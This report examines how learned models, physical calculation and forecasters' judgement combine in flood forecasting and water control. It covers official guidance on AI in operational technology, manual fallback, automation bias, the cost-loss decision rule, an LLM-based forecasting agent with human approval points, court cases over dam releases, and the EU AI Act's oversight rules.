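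Detecting attacks from water data matters most when, as in the April warning, screens and alarms no longer show the plant's actual state. In Braham, a worker noticed that the pump had stopped, so no algorithm was needed.

### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA and eight other security agencies, from seven countries including the Netherlands, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. This voluntary guidance for operators covers machine-learning models, large language models and AI agents. It begins by advising operators to consider whether they need AI or already have an established tool that would do.

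The agencies' main advice on networks is to send data out of the control network to the model rather than give the model standing access to that network. A forecasting model can easily work this way, but a controller cannot fully do so because its decisions have to reach the pumps. For controllers, the agencies want operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

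The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to have a fail-safe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor a model's output may get before they switch the model off, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. The forced actions and fixed switching levels at pumping stations fit this advice. Contracts with suppliers should give the operator the power to turn AI features off and should settle who may use the operating data. Operators should also ask whether the equipment can run without a constant connection to the supplier.

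Having a person approve decisions gives less protection than it seems to if that person sees only the screen. The agencies partly address this by recommending that staff learn to check a model's output against other sensors and their own senses. They also warn that false alarms tire and distract operators, and ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events they can expect.

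The agencies suggest that as an operator gains experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection. That may work in a factory, but it suits flood control poorly because a fixed maximum river level, unlike a learned normal range, still works in a record flood. The guidance contains no measured results and no worked example from a water system. Its one detailed case is a fictional power generator. The agencies acknowledge that existing technical standards for AI were mostly written for office systems, and they leave open whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

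### Running the pumps by hand

The FBI says the harm that attacks did to utilities in July depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation, and it advises utilities to practise this regularly. Manual operation works against attacks nobody foresaw, and it works equally well whether the fault is in a hacked controller or a learned model, though it requires time and staff.

Braham had time because of the water in its tower, but a polder in a storm has much less time. In the low-lying area of the earlier example, every hour without pumping leaves the water in the ditches about 1.2 cm higher. A two-hour outage like Braham's would add a little over 2 cm, which is tolerable. A full day without pumps would add 28 cm to a rise that was already 32 cm.

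Staffing is the harder limit on manual operation. Plymouth had 16 sites to run by hand in dry summer weather. A water board may have many more pumping stations, most of them unattended, and if an attack came during a flood, its staff would already be out inspecting dikes. A practical compromise is to cut each station's outside connections and let it run on fixed switching levels, so that staff need to visit only the stations that fail. This works only if the attacker has not changed the controller, or if the water board has a clean copy of the controller's software to reinstall, as Braham did.

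Manual operation also needs equipment and practice. ASIS International reports that Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has called for at least $3 billion in federal cybersecurity grants, part of which would replace ageing controls at water plants and strengthen manual ones. The joint guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. A learned controller that performs well on ordinary days gives them fewer occasions to run the pumps themselves, so a water board that adopts one has to schedule practice.

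## How operators weigh models, physical calculations and experience

Forecasters rarely issue a river model's output unchanged. They compare it with other models, gauge readings and what they know about the river before their agency issues a warning. Machine learning models are changing this work, and published comparisons differ on how much forecasters' corrections improve forecasts.

### From model output to warning

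Thomas Pagano, an Australian forecaster, spent 16 months visiting river forecasters in 24 countries. *Challenges of Operational River Forecasting* (Pagano, Wood and colleagues, 2014) describes the routine he saw. Forecasters check the incoming data, often by hand. They run a river model on measured weather up to the present to estimate how wet the basin is, then run it forward on a weather forecast. They also talk to meteorologists and dam managers, and work out what the predicted level would mean for particular roads and neighbourhoods.

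Flood services differ in how much people correct their models. Zhu, Wasti and colleagues (2021), in *Techniques to evaluate the modifier process of National Weather Service flood forecasts*, note that some services run with no human adjustment. At others, such as GloFAS, people mostly leave the model alone and use their judgement when they write the public forecast. Hydrologists at the US National Weather Service intervene throughout, changing the model's rainfall input, its soil wetness or its unit hydrograph, a curve that describes how a pulse of runoff reaches the gauge over time.

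When a model disagrees with a river gauge, forecasters need judgement to choose between correcting its rainfall and correcting its soil moisture. Suppose 40 mm of rain has fallen and the model sends half of it to the river, but the river gauge shows that 25 mm has run off. The rain gauges may have missed some rain, so that 50 mm really fell, or the soil may be wetter than the model assumes and have shed 62.5% of the rain. Both corrections reproduce the river gauge reading, but if another 40 mm is on its way, the rainfall correction predicts 20 mm of further runoff and the soil correction predicts 25 mm. A forecaster who knows that the fields upstream were already waterlogged would correct the soil moisture.

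Learned models now give operators one more forecast to compare. *Operational use of the NASA SPoRT Machine Learning Hydrologic Forecasts* (Welch, Macneil and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Weather Service's River Forecast Centers use forecasts from an LSTM that NASA trained with soil moisture data.

Forecasters who issue warnings are also blamed for mistakes. Lawsuits against them have almost never succeeded, according to Pagano and colleagues, but their careers do suffer. The head of the Philippine weather service lost the post after the agency failed to predict that a typhoon would hit Manila in 2010. Fear of liability makes forecasters prefer standard procedures to experimental techniques, which slows the adoption of learned models. Once a model becomes an agency's standard procedure, the same fear could make staff reluctant to overrule it.

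### Whether human correction improves forecasts

*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with forecasts issued by the California Nevada River Forecast Center, where hydrologists correct a process-based system. The forecasts covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022 and lead times from 1 to 96 hours, according to Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting*. The forecasters predicted flow and flood alerts better than the learned models, especially at longer lead times, and the learned models could do better only at very short ones. The forecasters did better even when the learned models received the observed weather, although the forecasters had to work from biased weather forecasts.

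This is strong evidence for the centre's system as a whole, but it does not show how much the forecasters themselves contributed. They also had a different model, and they may have known about planned reservoir releases, which matter on dammed rivers. A cleaner test would score the same model's forecasts before and after forecasters correct them.

*Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* (McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse pattern. Official Weather Service forecasts were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the learned model was significantly better after that. The model estimates the current state of the basin from recent rain, temperature and flow, and predicts future flow from that state. The difference between the two studies could come from the learned models, the rivers or the forecast offices. Running McEachran's model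 at the California sites would help to separate these explanations.

Workload is another argument for automation. The University of Minnesota's *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026), a press release about McEachran's model, calls manual adjustment labour-intensive and hard to scale up in an emergency. The Ohio River Forecast Center makes real-time flood forecasts for about 700 points. Correcting each forecast once, at five minutes apiece, would take about 58 hours.

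Zhu and colleagues tested whether such corrections could help in four small basins in the Ohio valley. They ran all 245 combinations of seven settings for past rain, five for soil moisture and seven for the unit hydrograph on 765 past floods, at lead times of up to 30 hours, and looked for the settings that came closest to the real peak. In winter it was usually best to leave the model unchanged. In one basin, more than 70% of the best winter runs at zero lead time used unmodified rainfall. Some changes helped in summer, when thunderstorms are hard to measure, but no setting helped consistently. The team advises forecasters to leave the settings unchanged except in a few circumstances, and expects better calibration to help more.

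These were possible corrections, however, not the ones that forecasters made. A good forecaster might raise the rainfall in one July storm and lower it in the next, which would look like inconsistency in a monthly summary. The model also received the rain that actually fell after the forecast began, so the study did not test corrections to the rain forecast. Zhu and colleagues point out that the agency has never systematically collected data on how its forecasters use these settings.

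Forecasters at CNR, the company that runs the hydropower plants on the Rhône, revise the output of its weather and river models. *Apport de l'expertise dans la prévision hydro-météorologique opérationnelle* (2019) reports that these revisions clearly improved the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of the forecasts and their estimates of flow volume and peak flow for the flood of 4 January 2018 and several others. The company was judging its own staff on a few floods, and the study leaves open whether people can also improve probabilistic forecasts.

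The evidence is best for corrections that use information the model lacks, and weak for routine adjustment of every forecast. Experience with a river does not automatically produce better forecasts of it. A 2007 analysis by Welles and others, cited by Pagano and colleagues, found that US operational flood forecasts had not become more skillful after decades of investment.

### Relying too much or too little on automated advice

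Pagano also led a 2016 review, *Automation and human expertise in operational river forecasting*. Hydrologists had published almost nothing on the subject, so the reviewers drew on meteorology and psychology. They warn that automation changes how people behave, sometimes for the worse, and that people may misjudge how good the automated guidance is.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a well-known aviation experiment on over-reliance. Volunteers performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, the volunteers using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those working without an aid. Some volunteers with the aid also followed its wrong advice even though it contradicted other instruments they knew to be fully reliable.

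People also sometimes rely too little on models. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with pay that depended on accuracy. Those who had watched the model forecast, and seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the person.

Neither experiment involved hydrologists, but a flood model could easily produce both effects. The model is right on most days, so staff spend years agreeing with it before a storm outside its training range arrives. If it badly misses a small flood, they may then ignore a later forecast that is correct. A forecaster who writes down an estimate before opening the model's forecast at least has something to compare it with.

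### Grounds for trusting each source

A learned model is most trustworthy within the range of its training data. A model trained on thousands of rivers is based on far more ordinary floods than any person has seen, and fatigue doesn't affect it.

Physical calculation is the better guide when a fixed limit determines the outcome. If more water flows into a canal than the pumps can remove, the level rises, whatever happened in similar weather before. Likewise, a gate cannot drain against a high tide. In a storm larger than any on record, a calculation that conserves water can still put bounds on the result, while a plain LSTM may forecast far too low because its output has a ceiling.

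Experience matters when the data lack a decisive fact. Pagano and colleagues describe a channel in Giza, Egypt, where rubbish blocks the flow under bridges during floods and water backs up into neighbourhoods. Ultrasonic river gauges often measure the top of a passing barge instead of the water. Hydropower plants can change a river's flow within minutes. The person on duty may know about these conditions, or can find out with a phone call.

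A forecaster's experience, like a model's training data, covers a limited range of floods. Someone who works on one river for 20 years has an 18% chance of seeing a 100-year flood there (1 − 0.99²⁰). Many agencies encourage their hydrologists to move every four or five years, which cuts the chance to about 5% per posting. In a record flood, a forecaster's sense of what the river usually does can therefore mislead, just as a learned model can.

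### Checks before acting on a forecast

An operator can check whether the coming storm is larger than any in the training data if the developer publishes the largest daily rainfall and flow the model trained on. Preferably, the developer also publishes the highest flow the model has ever predicted. If today's forecast is close to that flow, the operator should treat the forecast as a minimum.

A second check is to run the model again with more rain. On soaked ground, 20% more rain should raise the peak by roughly 20% or more. If the peak barely moved, as happened with the LSTM's highest peaks in the Swiss design-storm tests, an operator would know not to trust the forecast peak. Operators can also check the total volume by dividing the flood's runoff by the rain that produced it. For example, 80 mm of rain on 100 square kilometres is 8 million cubic metres of water. A forecast flood of 10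 million cubic metres would mean that 125% of the rain ran off, which is impossible without snowmelt or a large error in the rain measurements.

Agreement between models is reassuring only if they are independent. Two river models that use the same rain forecast will both miss a storm that is missing from the forecast. Even different kinds of models can share a weakness, as the LSTM, the hybrid and the plain hydrological model did on the rarest floods in the withheld-flood tests. Disagreement is more informative, since at least one of the models must be wrong.

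According to Pagano and colleagues, hydrologists mostly use rudimentary automatic checks on gauge data, if any, such as rejecting negative rainfall or a water level that changes too fast. The check on water level can delete readings from a real flash flood. For example, a rule that discarded any rise faster than 2 metres an hour would have deleted the readings from the Kerrville flood. Before rejecting a spike, an operator can check the next gauge upstream, a camera or the rain radar.

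Li and colleagues, who rescored Google's flood warnings, propose that before a model enters service, developers test it in the setting where people will use it and against the best system already in use there. They also want developers to show that the result holds under reasonable changes to the scoring rules. The California study is a rare example of a comparison with the system in use.

### The cost-loss rule

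Even a perfectly calibrated forecast leaves the operator with a decision. The simplest rule for it compares the cost of acting, C, with the loss that acting would avoid, L. Act when the probability of the flood, p, satisfies

p > C / L

If closing a road tunnel and putting up temporary barriers costs 2 million and avoids a loss of 50 million in a flood, acting is cheaper on average than waiting whenever the probability of a flood is above 2/50, or 4%. Under this rule, most closures will not be followed by a flood. At a probability of 5%, for example, 19 out of 20 warnings will be false.

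Only the avoidable part of the loss counts. If the barriers would save 20 million of the 50 million, the threshold rises to 10%.

The rule works only if the probability is accurate. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance of flooding. The operator expects spending 2 million to save only 0.5 million, so does nothing. If the true chance is 8%, doing nothing costs 4 million on average. Over 100 such occasions, the city would suffer about eight floods and lose about 400 million, while acting every time would have cost 200 million.

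| Model's probability | True probability | Decision | Average cost of that decision | Average cost of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | Do nothing | 4 million | 2 million |
| 8% | 1% | Act | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| 30% | 8% | Act | 2 million | 2 million |

In the last row, the model is off by almost a factor of four, but this does no harm because both numbers are above the 4% threshold. An error matters only when it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold, as happens for rare floods when a model underestimates peaks. If the model's maximum output is below the flood level, it will put the chance of a flood at practically zero, however much rain is coming.

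Checking the probabilities against experience takes a long time. If a city has had 30 forecasts of a 1% chance of flooding and no flood, the true chance could still be 8%, because at that rate 30 forecasts in a row would pass without a flood about 8% of the time. Pooling forecasts from many rivers helps, as does a second independent model. If the second model puts the chance at 9%, the average of the two is 5%, and the operator should act.

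The rule assumes that the operator faces the decision many times and can absorb an occasional bad result. A small town that could not survive a loss of 50 million should act at a probability below 4%. The rule also leaves out the option to wait, and it leaves out deaths unless someone assigns them a monetary value. If the barriers take three hours to put up and the flood is a day away, the operator can wait for the next forecast, which may settle the question, and still have time to put them up.

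Many forecasts never reach the public as probabilities. Pagano and colleagues write that a hydrologist who turns a probabilistic forecast into one number is in effect deciding how much risk a community should bear, perhaps without its consent. In a commentary on flood warning, Tran, Huan and Ivanov (2026) argue that services must communicate uncertainty in a way that allows for how people interpret it.

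### AI agents that follow a forecaster's procedure

Some researchers are now trying to write down the forecaster's routine so that a large language model can carry it out. In *Community HydroAgent*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent, which they built for the South Yamhill River in Oregon. A process-based model, rather than the language model, calculates the flow, using five sets of parameters that the team calibrated in advance on past floods of different sizes.

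When a storm approaches, the agent reads a description of it and retrieves the five most similar past floods. The similarity score covers rainfall, its duration and intensity, the wetness of the basin, the type of event and the initial flow, with weights set by the team's forecasters. From these cases the agent estimates ranges for the flood's peak and volume. A fixed check rejects any range that implies a runoff of less than 5% or more than 110% of the rain. Ordinary code then runs the river model with all five parameter sets and picks one whose result falls inside both ranges. The agent stops for a human forecaster's approval after the estimate, after the choice of parameters, and before the warning decision.

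In 14 floods from 2020 to 2024, the observed peak fell within the agent's range (or within 5% of it) 10 times and the volume 11 times. The ranges were typically 39% as wide as the peak. The resulting forecasts had a median KGE of 0.82, which dropped to 0.68 when the team replaced the language model's judgement with the full spread of the five similar floods. In a larger test on 129 floods, the gain was smaller, from 0.66 to between 0.72 and 0.75 depending on the language model. So the written procedure adds something to the river model, though the team never compared it with a human forecaster.

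The agent is least reliable in the largest floods. In February 1996 the river peaked at 1,326 cubic metres per second, nearly twice any other flood in the record, and every language model underestimated it. The team acknowledges that a method based on past cases cannot be fully trusted beyond them. The rules also transferred poorly to other rivers. On the Smith River in California, the agent's choice of parameters lowered the median KGE from 0.63 to 0.56. On the semi-arid Mission River in Texas, its ranges missed all eight peaks.

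The same agent can also give different answers to the same question. The team ran each of the 14 floods ten times with GPT-5.4. For half of them, the forecast was identical every time. For the others, the KGE varied by 0.11 to 0.72, and in one flood it fell from 0.67 to −0.05 in two of the ten runs. A duty forecaster who ran the agent once would not know whether the forecast would change on another run. Running it several times would show the spread and costs little. Eight newer language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had typical scores of 0.67 to 0.80, about the same as the older ones, which suggests that the library of past floods and the river model limit the scores.

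All of these tests used replays of past floods. The three approval points are a sensible design, but nobody has measured how often a tired forecaster would catch a wrong estimate at one of them, and the flight experiment gives reason to doubt that forecasters would do so reliably.

### Explanations graded by evidence

Operators also want to know why a model predicts a flood. Software can calculate how much each input contributed to the prediction, for example that rain accounts for most of a peak and the tide for the rest. The result may describe the model correctly but be wrong about the physical causes of the flood.

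*Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading each type of explanation as supported, partly supported, shown wrong, not checkable or not tested. The evidence comes from pairs of simulations with the same history and different future conditions. If 30 mm of extra rain raises the peak by 20 cm in the simulator and by 16 cm in the learned model, the model has recovered 80% of the response. Untrained copies of the model serve as a control, because they can also produce plausible-looking explanations.

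In tests by Zheng and colleagues on a simulated coastal network, four types of model recovered between 70% and 97% of the response to rain. They missed how a storm surge travels inland and the effect of operating the gates and pumps. The second gap is worse for an operator, who usually needs to know what will happen if the gate opens an hour earlier. This gap is also a reason for caution about learned schedules such as the one for South Florida, which depend on a neural network having learned what gates do, although the tests used different networks.

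Measuring accuracy did not reveal these faults. Two models with similar accuracy responded very differently to added rain, and one of them often predicted a lower peak where the simulator produced a higher one. Both passed the accuracy check, which is the only one possible on a real river because nobody can rerun a flood with more rain. For the six real regions in the study, which include canals in Miami and rivers in northern England, Zheng and colleagues therefore grade every explanation of what drove the water as not checkable locally.

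The same software can calculate the smallest amount of extra rain that would push the forecast over a warning level. An operator could use that amount as a safety margin, provided the model responds to rain correctly.

### The Wivenhoe Dam dispute

After the river flooded Brisbane in January 2011, Australian courts heard a long dispute over the judgement of the engineers operating Wivenhoe and Somerset dams, upstream of the city. No machine-learning model was involved. Investigators spent months examining whether the engineers had released too little water before the high flows arrived.

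The engineers faced a trade-off much like the one in the cost-loss rule. Releasing water early floods rural bridges, a modest but certain harm, while holding it back uses up the storage that protects the city. The engineers worked under a written manual that ranked these aims.

Property owners sued, and in *Rodriguez & Sons v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Auth* (2019) the Supreme Court of New South Wales found for them. The court noted that the dams controlled about half of the river's flow downstream. According to a summary of the judgment by Maurice Blackburn (2019), the law firm behind the class action, the court found that the engineers had not followed the manual, which put the safety of the dam and the avoidance of urban flooding above the rural bridges. By 11 January they had to make large releases to keep Wivenhoe from failing. The court did not accept that these were reasonable mistakes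 made in the heat of the moment, and found a systemic failure to apply a manual that the engineers had written themselves.

Ford and Gardner (2021), in *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*, put the compensation at about 800 million Australian dollars. Two of the three defendants, the State of Queensland and the company SunWater, settled their half of the liability, according to *Current Stage of Case*, a page by IMF Bentham, which funded the lawsuit. The third, the dam owner Seqwater, won its appeal in the NSW Court of Appeal in September 2021 (*Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons*).

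The appeal depended partly on how strictly a court should judge a public authority. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* explains that the trial judge had refused to apply a lower standard of care to Seqwater, under which an authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no comparable authority could have thought it reasonable. Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021) reports that the appeal judges applied the lower standard and found that Seqwater had not breached it. That finding concerns legal fault and does not show whether the releases were well timed.

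Two courts had years to study the same decisions, which the engineers had made in days, and reached opposite results. If a learned model had advised the engineers, the trial would probably have covered much the same questions, including what the procedure required and whether staff followed it. An agency that uses such a model would do well to save each forecast, the model version that produced it, and the forecaster's reason for following or overruling it.

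### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 will require some water operators to supervise their AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example of a safety component.

The EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

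The list of high-risk uses does not include flood defences. River forecasts, dike monitors, storm surge barriers and pumping stations that drain polders do not supply water, so on a plain reading the high-risk rules do not apply to AI used there. In the Netherlands, most of the water boards' systems fall outside the rules because separate companies supply the drinking water. Some cases are borderline, such as an inlet that feeds both a polder and a drinking water intake. A system that prioritises the dispatch of rescue services in a flood would be high-risk under a different entry.

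The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.
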